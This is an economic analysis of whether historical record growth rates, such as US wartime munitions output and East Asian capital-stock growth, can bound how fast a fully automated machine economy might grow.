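# Historical maximum rates of industrial expansion and the growth of a machine economy

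## What past growth rates can and cannot limit

A machine economy would produce everything, including its own machines, without human labor. None exists, but several researchers have estimated how fast one could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that it could double its physical output about once a year, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tentatively estimates that the first doublings of a self-reproducing robot workforce would also take about a year each. No large economy has come near that pace. The largest annual rise in US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) since 1930 was 18.9 percent after inflation, according to the official series in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). *US GDP by Year Compared to Recessions and Events*, a table of the same figures, dates that rise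 to 1942, when the country was mobilizing for war.

Most economists expect far less from AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists forecast American growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, which would double the economy in about 20 years. Part of this gap comes from different premises, because the survey's scenario specifies what AI systems can do but not how widely they are used. In the technical post *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder goes further and treats any forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation will not happen. The survey only partly supports this, because its experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it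 would arrive.

Binder argues that a machine economy might grow differently from ours because we cannot manufacture workers. Extra factories would stand idle without people to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. A machine economy could build its workers along with its factories and put most of its output back into growth.

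### Growth rates and doubling times

An annual growth rate compares one year's output with the previous year's. A continuous rate, g, treats growth as compounding at every instant, so output after t years is e^(gt) times its starting level. Output doubles when e^(gt) equals 2, which takes 0.693/g years. An annual rate r is equivalent to a continuous rate of ln(1 + r). The two rates are almost the same at 3 percent, but an annual rate of 70 percent is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 53 percent, so a reader who confuses them at such high rates will badly misjudge a forecast.

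| Rate | Doubling time if the rate is annual | Doubling time if the rate is continuous | Annual growth that the continuous rate gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.1 years | 3.0% |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.9 years | 10.5% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 35% |
| 70% | 1.3 years | 1.0 year | 101% |

An economy that doubles every year has an annual growth rate of 100 percent and a continuous rate of about 0.69. The American economy would have doubled in four years at its 1942 growth rate, but that rate did not last, and long runs of growth are slower than the best single years. *The Growth Report*, a study of sustained high growth, counts 13 economies that averaged 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years after 1950, a pace that doubles output in about a decade. Werker (2012), in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, searched World Bank data for 1960 to 2010 and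 found 33 episodes in which a country averaged at least 10 percent over eight years or longer, the longest being China's from 1977 to 2010.

Because growth compounds, the gap between these records and the forecasts is larger than it looks. Growing 10 percent a year for ten years multiplies output by 2.6, while doubling every year for ten years multiplies it by 1,024.

### Utilization, conversion and new capacity

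Output can rise because producers use existing plant more intensively, switch it to a different product, or build more plant. Published growth figures usually mix these three sources, which differ greatly in how long they can continue.

Utilization is the share of capacity in use, including the number of shifts worked. A factory that runs one 40-hour shift a week is active for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so it could in principle quadruple its output without new machines. Estimates of unused capacity depend on how capacity is defined. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses two official figures for American mining: a Federal Reserve estimate that mines use 85 percent of their capacity, and an average working week of 46 hours, or 27 percent of the time available. The figures can both be right because the Federal Reserve assumes realistic work schedules when it estimates capacity.

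Many of the highest national growth rates on record come from existing capacity returning to use. Macau's economy grew by 80.5 percent in 2023, the top figure in the CIA's *Country Comparisons*. Global Finance classes such jumps as one-off rebounds, in this case from tourists returning after Covid. China's recovery in the 1960s is a larger example. According to World Bank figures in Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026), its economy shrank by 27.3 percent in 1961 and 5.6 percent in 1962, then grew by 10.3, 18.2 and 17.0 percent in the next three years. Compounding these rates shows that China still produced about a tenth less in 1964 than in 1960, despite growing by 18 percent that year.

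Conversion means switching existing plant and workers from one product to another. American carmakers sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941 but only 139 in 1943, after their factories had switched to war production, according to San Jose State University's *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*. Conversion can make one product's output rise sharply while the economy's total output hardly changes, because every converted factory stops making something else.

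Building new capacity is slow, because someone has to produce and install the additional buildings, machines and infrastructure before they yield anything, but it can compound. Running existing factories longer or converting them to other products has a fixed limit. No factory can run for more than 168 hours a week, and one that already makes only tanks has no capacity left to convert to tank production.

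An invented example shows how far apart these measures can drift. A factory has buildings and machines worth $100 million. On one shift, it could turn out 500 tanks a year if it made nothing else. In peacetime it gives 22 percent of its machine time to tanks and the rest to tractors, so it makes 110 tanks a year. Then a war begins:

- The managers drop the tractors. Tank output rises from 110 to 500.
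- They hire a second shift, and output doubles to 1,000.
- They add a new wing for $10 million and run it the same way, which brings another 100 tanks.

Tank output has risen tenfold, from 110 to 1,100, while the capital stock (the buildings and machines in existence) has grown by a tenth. If this took two years, tank output doubled about every seven months, while the capital stock would take more than 14 years to double at its own rate. A third shift might raise output by another half. After that, doubling tank output would take roughly $110 million of new plant, so extrapolating from the first two years would badly overestimate later growth. The same caution applies to American munitions output after 1940, because it rose much faster than the plant that made it.

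Over many doublings, a machine economy's growth depends on how fast it adds new capacity. Running machines for longer hours gives a one-time increase in output, but it also permanently raises the growth rate, because a machine tool that works day and night makes more machine tools in a year.

### Why small beginnings grow fast

A growth rate is an increase divided by the starting amount. A firm that made one robot last year and eleven this year grew by 1,000 percent. A firm that went from making a million robots to 1.1 million grew by only 10 percent, but its output rose by ten thousand times as much.

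Guyana is the standard modern example. The Caribbean Development Bank's *Country Economic Review 2022* reports that its economy grew by 62.3 percent in 2022, while its non-oil economy grew by 11.5 percent. Guyana had begun pumping oil only in December 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Guyana's oil-driven economy has seen the world's fastest growth*. S&P Global's *The world's fastest growing economy* (2023) puts the petroleum sector's share of GDP at 0.2 percent in 2015 and 57.3 percent in 2022. One new industry outgrew the rest of a small economy, which could happen only once. Oil and other natural resources drove or enabled 17 of the 33 episodes that Werker found, and nine were at least partly recoveries from conflict.

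Small industries can also grow faster by drawing on the rest of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would allow, because outside investors would invest heavily in them. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years, by Forethought's account, and their makers similarly relied on outside resources, buying steel, glass, machinery and labor from an economy many times their size. An entire economy has no such outside supplier, so one product's doubling time is poor evidence for how fast all production could double together.

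The same arithmetic delays the effect of a fast-growing sector on the total. Suppose automated factories produce a thousandth of a country's output and double every year. In the first year they add 0.1 percent to the total, and they need ten years to match the original economy. Outside investment would shorten this time, but even allowing for it, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation, already a large industry, would take about four years to double. Slow national growth in the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence against a fast-growing machine economy later.

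### Three ways to read a historical maximum

Suppose the fastest growth on record for a whole economy is 20 percent a year. People draw three conclusions from such a figure, and each needs its own support.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a historical maximum growth rate is that the rate is possible. One case is enough, provided that the measurement is sound and the claim concerns the same quantity. A tenfold rise in tank production shows that tank production can rise tenfold, but not that the stock of machine tools can. Used this way, a historical maximum is never evidence against a forecast of faster growth.

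A stronger conclusion is that the historical maximum is a ceiling. This holds only if growth stopped at a real limit while people were trying hard to go faster, and if the same limit applies to a machine economy. People in peacetime economies mostly do not try that hard, since they prefer to consume most of what they make. The longer record also gives reason to doubt that the maximum is a ceiling. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the Second World War. The underlying numbers are educated guesses, but an observer in 1700 who took the farming era's typical pace for a ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of about 60. These two accelerations show that a growth rate can last for thousands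 of years and still be exceeded, though they do not make a third acceleration likely.

The remaining conclusion treats past cases as a reference class, a set of cases used to estimate how a new one will go. For that estimate, the whole distribution of growth rates matters more than the maximum. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) argues that abnormally rapid growth rarely persists. An earlier version, *Asia-phoria meet regression to the mean*, adds that very fast episodes tend to be short and to end with a fall back toward the world average. A reply on an LSE blog objects that success is by nature exceptional, so the average country is no guide to what can happen. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it gives no reason to think sustained rapid growth is more likely than Pritchett and Summers suggest.

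A reference class needs the new case to resemble the old ones in whatever determined their growth. Every country in these datasets depended on human workers, and a machine economy would not. A skeptic can choose a different class, new general-purpose technologies. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed did cite the past effects of such technologies on growth, along with historical base rates and slow adoption. On that view, the machine economy is one more invention that enthusiasts expect to transform the economy. Deciding which class is right requires knowing what caused past growth, and above all what limited it, which counting cases cannot show.

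Economists call an input or condition a binding constraint if relaxing it would have raised growth at that moment. A maximum growth rate reached under one constraint is only a lower bound on what the others would allow. For example, a country might need one worker for each machine. Its workshops could expand the stock of machines by 60 percent a year and its power stations could expand by 25 percent, but its workforce grows by 2 percent. If workers grow no more productive, output also grows by 2 percent in every year on record. If robots then replace the workers, growth rises to 25 percent, where electricity becomes the binding constraint. The earlier record would have shown only that the electricity supply could grow by at least 2 percent a year.

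If electricity had always been what limited growth, the past maximum growth rate would still be informative, and robots would help only to the extent that a shortage of workers had slowed the building of power stations.

There are reasons to think labor has been the constraint on growth for modern economies as a whole. Open Philanthropy describes growth models in which more output once supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After about 1880, families had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this feedback loop, and growth stopped accelerating. Machines that build machines could restore a similar loop.

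The constraint has to be removed almost completely, though. In a preliminary model by Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, the remaining human tasks are weak links that limit total output. Continued automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labor ran short again. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is more plausible for packing boxes than for repairing chip-making equipment.

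Several kinds of evidence help show which constraints limited past growth and how fast growth was under them. National accounts measure the growth of whole capital stocks. War production and state-led industrialization show how much governments could raise output when they put it ahead of consumption, and what people lost as a result. Data on China's steel, cement and solar industries include physical quantities, which are harder to distort than prices. Construction histories show the shortest time anyone has taken to turn materials into a working factory. Formal models use such data to estimate growth rates for an economy that nobody has yet observed.

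## How fast whole capital stocks have grown

Statisticians usually estimate a country's stock of machines, buildings, roads and other capital from records of past spending, using the perpetual inventory method. They start with a guess at the stock in some early year, add each year's investment, and subtract depreciation, the value that existing assets lose as they age and wear out. Before doing this, they convert all the spending to the prices of a single year. Otherwise, a country that bought ten cranes every year at rising prices would seem to be buying more cranes each year.

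Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year with a capital stock worth $250 billion. It invests $45 billion, while 5 percent of the old stock, or $12.5 billion, wears out. The stock grows by 13 percent, to $282.5 billion. The IMF uses a slightly stricter version of this calculation, in which new assets enter service halfway through the year and so lose half a year's depreciation. That would lower the growth rate here by about half a percentage point.

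### What a one-year doubling would require

The same arithmetic gives a general formula for the growth rate of capital, g:

g = s/v − δ

Here s is the investment rate (the share of output spent on new capital), v is the capital-output ratio (the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output) and δ is the depreciation rate. In the example, capital grows at 0.45/2.5 − 0.05 = 0.13, or 13 percent a year. At that rate it doubles in 5.3 years if growth compounds continuously and 5.7 years if it compounds annually.

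This is an identity, meaning it is true by definition. It cannot predict anything alone, since v may change as capital accumulates, but it does show how far an economy is from a given growth rate. Doubling in one year takes a continuous growth rate of 69 percent, which requires an s/v of about 0.74, compared with 0.18 in the example.

| Term | In the example | Value needed for a one-year doubling if only this term changes |
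|---|---|---|
| Investment rate | 45% | 186% |
| Capital-output ratio | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| Depreciation rate | 5% | −51% |

No country can invest 186 percent of its output without outside help. Machines that never wore out would raise growth only to 18 percent, and negative depreciation would require old machines to multiply by themselves. Only a change in the capital-output ratio could in principle produce the required growth alone, but the whole capital stock would then have to be worth no more than about seven months of output.

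Combining higher investment with a lower capital-output ratio is more realistic than changing only one. If the country consumed nothing and reinvested everything, its capital would grow by 35 percent a year and double in about two years. To double in one year, it would also need a capital-output ratio of about 1.35, close to half the ratio in the example. Forecasts of a one-year doubling must therefore assume an end to consumption as well as capital that is cheaper or used more intensively, for example by running factories day and night.

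### The fastest growth on record

The most widely used international estimates of capital stocks come from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0* (2025), which covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, republishes its figures by country. Singapore's capital stock slightly more than doubled between 1968 and 1973 (*Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Singapore*). Peak growth rates were a little lower in South Korea (*Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*) and China (*Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*).

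The best figures for Taiwan come from *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994), a study of how much of East Asia's growth came from additional capital and labor. Young left out agriculture and land and reported averages for fixed periods, so the Taiwanese rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Economy | Fastest short period | Annual growth of capital | Doubling time | Fastest decade | Annual growth of capital | Doubling time |
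|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1968–73 | 15.8% | 4.7 years | 1966–76 | 13.2% | 5.6 years |
| South Korea | 1975–80 | 13.5% | 5.5 years | 1986–96 | 12.2% | 6.0 years |
| China | 2006–11 | 13.2% | 5.6 years | 2002–12 | 12.9% | 5.7 years |
| Taiwan, outside agriculture | 1966–70 | 16.4% | 4.6 years | 1970–80 | 14.7% | 5.1 years |

The decade figures are close together, even though these economies differed greatly in size, politics and period. Growth was faster in some single years, reaching 17.9 percent in Singapore in 1971 and 17.1 percent in South Korea in 1978. China's record is probably the most relevant to a machine economy, because a country that large has to make most of its own capital, while Singapore could import machines it could not build.

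The table has no rate for Japan, whose long boom came earlier. Productivity played a larger part there. Young reproduces estimates that Japan's total factor productivity (TFP, output per combined unit of labor and capital) grew 4.1 percent a year from 1952 to 1973. His own estimate for South Korea is 1.6 percent a year from 1966 to 1990.

Capital stocks can grow faster during oil booms and postwar recoveries, but, just as with output, these episodes are a poor guide to self-sustaining growth. An oil exporter buys machines abroad with income that owes little to its existing machines, and postwar repairs yield unusually large gains only until they are finished.

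Manufacturing has grown faster than whole economies. By Young's figures, South Korea's manufacturing output grew by 22.6 percent a year from 1966 to 1970. From 1966 to 1990 it grew by 15.1 percent a year, reaching about 29 times its starting level. In the late 1960s, manufacturers' capital grew by 23.7 percent a year, and capital in the industry group that includes mining, construction and utilities grew by 30 percent a year, fast enough to double in 2.6 years.

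Like other fast-growing sectors, these drew on the rest of the economy. Korean manufacturing employment rose by 11 percent a year in the late 1960s, faster than any national workforce could grow. Rapid manufacturing growth does not always transform an economy. In southeastern Europe before 1939, modern manufacturing expanded without much change in the structure of the economy around it, according to O'Rourke and Williamson (2017) in *The Spread of Modern Industry to the Periphery since 1871*.

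### How far to trust the estimates

Statisticians estimate capital stocks from decades of spending records, so the estimates include the errors in those records as well as errors introduced by the estimation itself. Berlemann and Wesselhöft (2014), in *Estimating Aggregate Capital Stocks Using the Perpetual Inventory Method*, found that countries apply the method with considerably different assumptions, which makes their estimates difficult to compare.

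Asset lives are easy to get wrong, since nobody knows exactly how long a factory will remain useful, but such errors affect the size of the capital stock more than its growth rate. If investment has long grown by 10 percent a year, the stock settles at about 6.7 times annual investment with 5 percent depreciation, or 5 times with 10 percent depreciation, and grows by 10 percent a year in both cases. Young likewise found that moderate changes in the depreciation rates made little difference to his results.

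A bad starting stock does more damage to growth rates, at least for the first decades. If the initial guess is too high, new investment looks small beside it and growth seems slow. South Korea may be an example. Its 1953 capital stock in the Penn data is 5.2 times the output given in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*. Yet Young reports that the country was then investing only about 5 percent of its output, enough at 5 percent depreciation to maintain a stock worth just one year's output. Young's own method infers the starting stock from how fast investment grew in the first five years of data. The two sets of estimates diverge widely at first and then converge:

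| Period | Growth of South Korean capital, Young (outside agriculture) | Growth of South Korean capital, FRED |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 1970–75 | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| 1975–80 | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| 1980–85 | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| 1985–90 | 10.5% | 11.3% |

*Continuous annual rates.*

Leaving out farms explains some of the difference, but the estimates converge, as they would if the difference came mainly from the starting stocks. An error in the initial figure matters less as the original assets wear out and new ones outnumber them. For Singapore from 1966 to 1970, the same two sources agree almost exactly, at 11.9 and 12.0 percent. So South Korea's true peak may have come in the late 1960s, and it may have been as high as 18 percent a year. Even at that rate, the capital stock would take about four years to double.

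Errors in price indexes can distort measured growth for as long as they last. If officials underestimate the inflation of machinery prices by 3 percentage points a year, they overestimate the growth of real investment by about the same amount and, gradually, the growth of the capital stock too. Young found that Singapore's official volume index made no price correction for at least 40 percent of manufacturing output. In February 2023 the Groningen Growth and Development Centre changed how it calculated some investment prices, which mainly affected its figures for capital growth. Soviet estimates for the 1930s depend even more on the choice of prices.

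The investment rate is just as sensitive to the prices used. FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Singapore*, which values investment at internationally comparable prices, puts the 1960 rate at 46 percent. Young, using Singapore's own prices from a later year, puts it at 11 percent. The identity can therefore give very different growth rates when the investment rate comes from one source and the capital-output ratio from another.

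Measured growth rates also depend on what counts as capital. Young discusses an earlier study that estimated South Korea's capital stock grew only 3.4 percent a year between 1960 and 1973. Land and farm inventories made up 68 percent of that stock in 1959, and the amount of land hardly changed. Over roughly the same years, the stock of business machinery grew fivefold, and the stock of factories and other nonresidential buildings grew almost ninefold. The figures for machinery and factories are a better guide to the growth of a machine economy.

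The perpetual inventory method also counts investment whether or not it was useful. A steel furnace that never makes usable steel enters the stock at its full cost. China's fastest year in the Penn data is 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, when the recorded stock rose by 16.1 percent. The stock was still growing slightly in 1961, when output collapsed. The collapse had several causes, but the 1959 figure is a better measure of effort than of useful capacity.

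None of these problems is large enough to hide a one-year doubling. But they make a difference of two or three percentage points between countries hard to interpret, and they are a reason to prefer ten-year averages to the best single year.

### Why capital did not grow faster

Consumption was the largest use of output, even in countries that invested heavily. In Young's figures, South Korea's investment rate rose from about 5 percent in the early 1950s to nearly 40 percent by 1991, and Taiwan's rose from 10 percent to a peak of 27 percent in 1975. Singapore's reached 47 percent in 1984, which still left more than half of output for other purposes. Some of the investment only replaced worn-out capital. In the example at the start, $12.5 billion of the $45 billion invested offsets the year's wear, so less than a third of the country's output expands the stock.

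High investment did not guarantee fast capital growth, however. In 1984 Singapore invested an exceptional share of its output, but its capital grew by 12.9 percent, well below the 1971 rate, because its capital-output ratio had risen. From 1966 to 1990, output per unit of capital fell by about 3 percent a year in Singapore, 3.3 percent in South Korea and 2.7 percent in Taiwan, so by the end each unit of capital yielded roughly half as much output as at the start.

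Economists call this diminishing returns to capital per worker. A machinist with no lathe gains a lot from getting one, less from a second, and almost nothing from a fifth. Economists estimate the effect from capital's share of national income, assuming that markets pay for each input according to what it adds. In South Korea outside agriculture, that share averaged 32 percent, so 10 percent more capital with the same workers would have raised output by only about 3 percent. In Young's accounts, capital input grew by 13.7 percent a year but contributed only about 4.4 percentage points of the 10.4 percent annual growth in output. More and better-educated labor contributed about as much, and TFP contributed the remaining 1.6 points.

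In the example economy, the workforce and technology stay fixed while capital doubles twice. The investment rate stays at 45 percent, and capital's share of income is 32 percent, the same as South Korea's.

| Capital stock | Annual output | Capital-output ratio | Share of output needed for replacement | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $100 billion | 2.5 | 12.5% | 13% |
| $500 billion | $125 billion | 4.0 | 20% | 6% |
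| $1,000 billion | $156 billion | 6.4 | 32% | 2% |

After capital has doubled twice, growth has almost stopped, though people are saving as much as before. Most of their investment now maintains machines that have too few workers to run them. If the workforce had also doubled each time, output would have kept pace with capital and growth would have stayed at 13 percent.

The East Asian economies postponed this slowdown by raising their investment rates and employing more people. In Hong Kong, where the investment rate stayed roughly constant, capital grew about 8 percent a year, only slightly faster than output. In Singapore the working share of the population rose from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990, while the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16 to 66 percent. South Korea and Taiwan also moved people from farms into factories. Young describes such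 gains as one-time increases, and Singapore could not have nearly doubled its working share again.

A machine economy could build its own workers, so it would escape this source of diminishing returns. Its capital-output ratio would not have to rise unless land, minerals or energy became scarce instead. A steady ratio would keep growth from slowing, but would not make it faster at the start. With the example's investment rate and capital-output ratio, such an economy would keep doubling every five years or so, about as fast as China did between 2002 and 2012.

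## What the United States expanded in 1940–1945

Between 1940 and 1944, American aircraft output doubled about once a year, the pace that Binder and Forethought expect of a machine economy. Manufacturing capital grew about a tenth as fast in the 1940s. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) reproduces the official totals for the best-known products.

| Period | Military aircraft | Merchant ships | Merchant ships, million tons | Tanks |
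|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1940–December 1941 | 23,240 | 136 | 1.6 | 4,203 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 760 | 8.1 | 23,884 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1,949 | 19.3 | 29,497 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,786 | 16.4 | 17,565 |
| January–July 1945 | 43,137 | 794 | 7.9 | 11,184 |

*The first row covers 18 months and the last covers seven. The ships are those of the Maritime Commission, which ran the merchant shipbuilding program.*

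Growth was fastest at the start. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018) reports that aircraft production rose 219 percent, from 6,086 in 1940 to 19,433 in 1941. By 1944 annual growth had slowed to 12 percent. Counting aircraft understates the later growth because the planes were getting bigger. Between 1942 and 1944 their number doubled, but their combined airframe weight rose three and a half times. Tank output fell by 40 percent in 1944, partly because the army needed fewer of some types.

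### Fast munitions, slow capital

The aircraft figures look very different beside broader measures from the same decade.

| What grew | Period | Total growth | Continuous annual rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft made | 1940–44 | 16-fold | 69% | 1.0 year |
| All munitions, at constant prices | 1941–44 | 7-fold | 66% | 1.0 year |
| Industrial materials | 1939–42 | 35% | 10% | 6.9 years |
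| Total national output | 1941–44 | 22% | 6.5% | 10.6 years |
| Manufacturing capital | 1941–48 | 60% | 6.75% | 10.3 years |

The figures for munitions and total output come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the federal agency that directed the wartime economy. The materials figure comes from Moore's *Production of Industrial Materials in World Wars I and II* (1944). Moore tracked 47 materials, such as steel, copper and cotton, because they changed little when factories switched from cars to tanks, even though the finished products had almost nothing in common.

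Output of these materials stopped rising by June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, and Moore found no substantial change over the next two years. Most of the increase in munitions output came after June 1941, as the United States gave war production a larger share of a nearly constant supply of materials. By 1944, the armed forces and merchant shipbuilders were taking 55 percent of the country's carbon steel and 78 percent of its aluminum.

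The capital estimate comes from *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), which compares 1941 with 1948 because both were, in economic terms, peacetime years. This avoids some problems with wartime prices. Private manufacturing capital alone grew by 3.9 percent a year over that period. Government-owned plant, much of it run by private firms, accounts for the rest of the 6.75 percent. It added about 8 percent to the private stock in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944.

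Growth during the war itself may have been faster than the seven-year average. If private capital stayed flat from 1941 to 1944, for example, the total would have risen from 108 to 150 percent of the private stock. That is about 11 percent a year, fast enough to double the total in a little over six years. The assumption is rough but plausible, since private spending on factory construction fell from $678 million in 1941 to $225 million in 1943, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. If private capital instead grew at its 3.9 percent average, the total would have grown by about 15 percent a year. South Korean manufacturers' capital grew faster than either figure in the late 1960s, at 23.7 percent a year.

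Field thinks his estimate probably understates the capital's productive capacity, because the stock was getting younger and contained more equipment and fewer buildings. Even after a large correction, that capacity would have grown far less than munitions output.

### Where the extra munitions came from

The surge in production came from using idle plant and workers, converting factories to war production, running plants for longer hours and building new ones. These sources overlap, since an unemployed man who took a night shift at a converted car factory counts under the first three. The increase therefore can't be divided exactly among them, but the records show roughly where each one mattered.

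The expansion first drew on **idle plant and workers**. The number of unemployed Americans fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 0.7 million in 1944. According to Moore, steelworks ran at 65 percent of capacity in 1939 and coal mines at 58 percent. Steel output then rose by 63 percent in three years, while steelmaking capacity rose by only 8 percent. These figures imply that the mills ran at about 98 percent of capacity in 1942 (0.65 × 1.63 / 1.08), so nearly all the growth came from existing furnaces. Recovery from a slump can produce such growth without a war. A similar index of materials output rose by 41 percent between 1932 and 1935, as the country came out of the worst of the Depression.

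Conversion mattered most in metalworking. In 1939 carmakers used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber. Their leaders resisted giving up car production and argued, wrongly in Field's view, that they could convert only a small part of their plant to military work. Modest cutbacks began in August 1941. The government banned car sales from January 1, 1942, and production stopped on February 22. Manufacturers sent half-finished cars and many specialized tools to be melted down.

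Other industries also switched products. By April 1943, 58 percent of the workers in 35 metalworking industries were in plants that had changed their main product, according to figures Moore cites. The share was 100 percent in the washing machine industry but only 7 percent in the radio industry, presumably because the military also needed radios.

From 1941 to 1944, annual war output rose by $44 billion in 1939 prices while other output fell by $20 billion, according to the War Production Board's national accounts. Roughly 45 percent of the increase therefore replaced other output, and the rest was growth in total output. Household consumption fell by less than $2 billion, so most of the decline in other output must have been in private investment and civilian government spending.

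The effect of **longer operating hours** is harder to isolate. Factory workers put in 309 million hours a week in 1939 and 628 million in July 1943. The number of workers rose by 70 percent and the average working week from 37.7 to 45.2 hours, so the longer week explains about a quarter of the increase. The totals do not show how many of the additional workers joined new shifts on existing machines and how many staffed new plants. But total hours doubled while plant grew much less, so the average machine must have been in use for more of the week.

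**New plant** was decisive in a few industries. Public spending on industrial construction rose from $14 million in 1939 to $3.5 billion in 1942. Aircraft makers had 13 million square feet of production space before the war and 167 million in 1943, according to Gropman. This 13-fold increase is close to the 15-fold rise in the number of planes made between 1939 and 1943. Some of the space may have been in converted buildings, but the industry's own floor space doubled nearly once a year, so extra shifts and the use of car factories explain only part of the rise in output. Like other small industries, aircraft making drew its steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy.

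### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, took about three years to go from groundbreaking to peak output. Ford broke ground in April 1941, completed the first whole B-24 there in September 1942, and reached peak output in 1944.

For the first 17 months, the site used materials, tools and labor without producing a complete aircraft. Raising production from there to full output took even longer. The plant took three years in all to reach its peak, which is most of the time the United States spent at war. An economy that doubled every year would grow eightfold in that time.

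Part of the delay came from trying to mass-produce a machine whose design kept changing. The military repeatedly sent alterations, and Ford eventually refused to accept more. Thousands of aircraft from mass producers such as Ford went straight from the assembly line to 19 modification centers, where mechanics sometimes ripped out newly installed equipment and replaced it. Production totals somewhat overstate how many planes were ready to fly, because they count these aircraft when they left the factory.

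Shipyards, which made a simpler product, expanded faster. They completed seven Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels based on an old British design, by the end of 1941, then 597 in 1942 and 1,238 in 1943. Each ship took 105 days to build in July 1942 and, less than a year later, just over 50. Halving the building time lets a yard deliver up to twice as many ships from the same berths, so some of this growth needed no new berths.

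### Materials that needed new capacity

Steel had idle furnaces to restart, but for three other materials the country had to build most of the capacity it needed.

| Material | Starting output | Wartime high | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | about 300 million pounds (1939) | 1.8 billion pounds (1943) | 6-fold | 1.5 years |
| Magnesium | about 7 million pounds (1939) | 340 million pounds (1944) | nearly 50-fold | 0.9 years |
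| Synthetic rubber | 8,383 long tons (1941) | 753,111 long tons (1944) | 90-fold | 0.5 years |

*The starting figures for aluminum and magnesium follow from the multiples that the War Production Board reports. Its statistical tables use a different aluminum series, which reaches 2.4 billion pounds in 1943. Magnesium's high is its 1944 total, though monthly output peaked that January.*

Each industry began small. In 1938 a single company made all of the country's new aluminum. Synthetic rubber was barely an industry until the war with Japan cut off most natural rubber. Americans had been using about 500,000 tons of natural rubber a year. The new plants mostly replaced these lost imports, so the 90-fold increase in synthetic rubber output is weak evidence of how fast the total supply of rubber could grow.

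In 1944 the United States made about 1.8 million short tons of aluminum, magnesium and synthetic rubber combined, against 90 million tons of steel ingots. Steel output had grown by 8 percent since 1941, a pace that would double it in about 26 years. Electricity, another large industry, also expanded slowly, with generating capacity rising 26 percent between 1939 and 1944. Some forecasts use growth multipliers from wartime rubber or aircraft, the part of the economy that was easiest to expand.

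Aluminum and magnesium output stopped growing because the country had enough of both metals. The War Production Board reports that about half of the capacity for making aluminum ingots closed during 1944, with most of it kept on standby. Magnesium output peaked at 42 million pounds a month in January 1944, and planners scheduled only 7.5 million a month for 1945. These growth rates are therefore lower bounds on what was physically possible for a small industry with priority access to a large economy's resources.

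### Why the production index is weak evidence

The usual figure for wartime industrial growth is much higher than Moore's 35 percent. Time's *Government Swan Song* reports that the head of the War Production Board claimed industrial production had more than doubled in five years. Gropman says in one place that it doubled and in another that it tripled.

The standard measure, the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production (1939 = 100), stood at 168 in 1942 and 190 in July 1943. Moore's materials index stood at 135 in 1942. The gap comes mainly from industries whose products were too varied, or changed too quickly, to count. For these, the Federal Reserve multiplied hours worked by estimated output per hour. For machinery, it estimated output per hour by extending the prewar trend along a gently rising straight line.

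Suppose a car factory hires 5,000 people to install new tools and learn to make tank parts. For six months they produce almost nothing, but the index counts their hours as output, assuming slightly higher productivity than in peacetime. An index built this way cannot show a wartime fall in productivity, which Field argues occurred in American manufacturing.

Industries whose output was measured by hours worked made up 32 percent of the index before the war and 51 percent by July 1943. Without them, the index stood at 136 in both 1942 and July 1943, almost exactly where Moore's index had leveled off.

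Moore shows how much estimates of output growth depend on the assumed productivity of workers in converted plants. Employment in the 35 metalworking industries rose by 85 percent between June 1940 and April 1943. If workers in converted plants produced four-fifths as much as those in unconverted ones, the industries' total output rose by 96 percent. If they produced the same amount, it rose by 122 percent, and if they produced a quarter more, by 154 percent. He thought people could probably find ample justification for any of these assumptions, and concluded that it was best not to measure total industrial production across the conversion.

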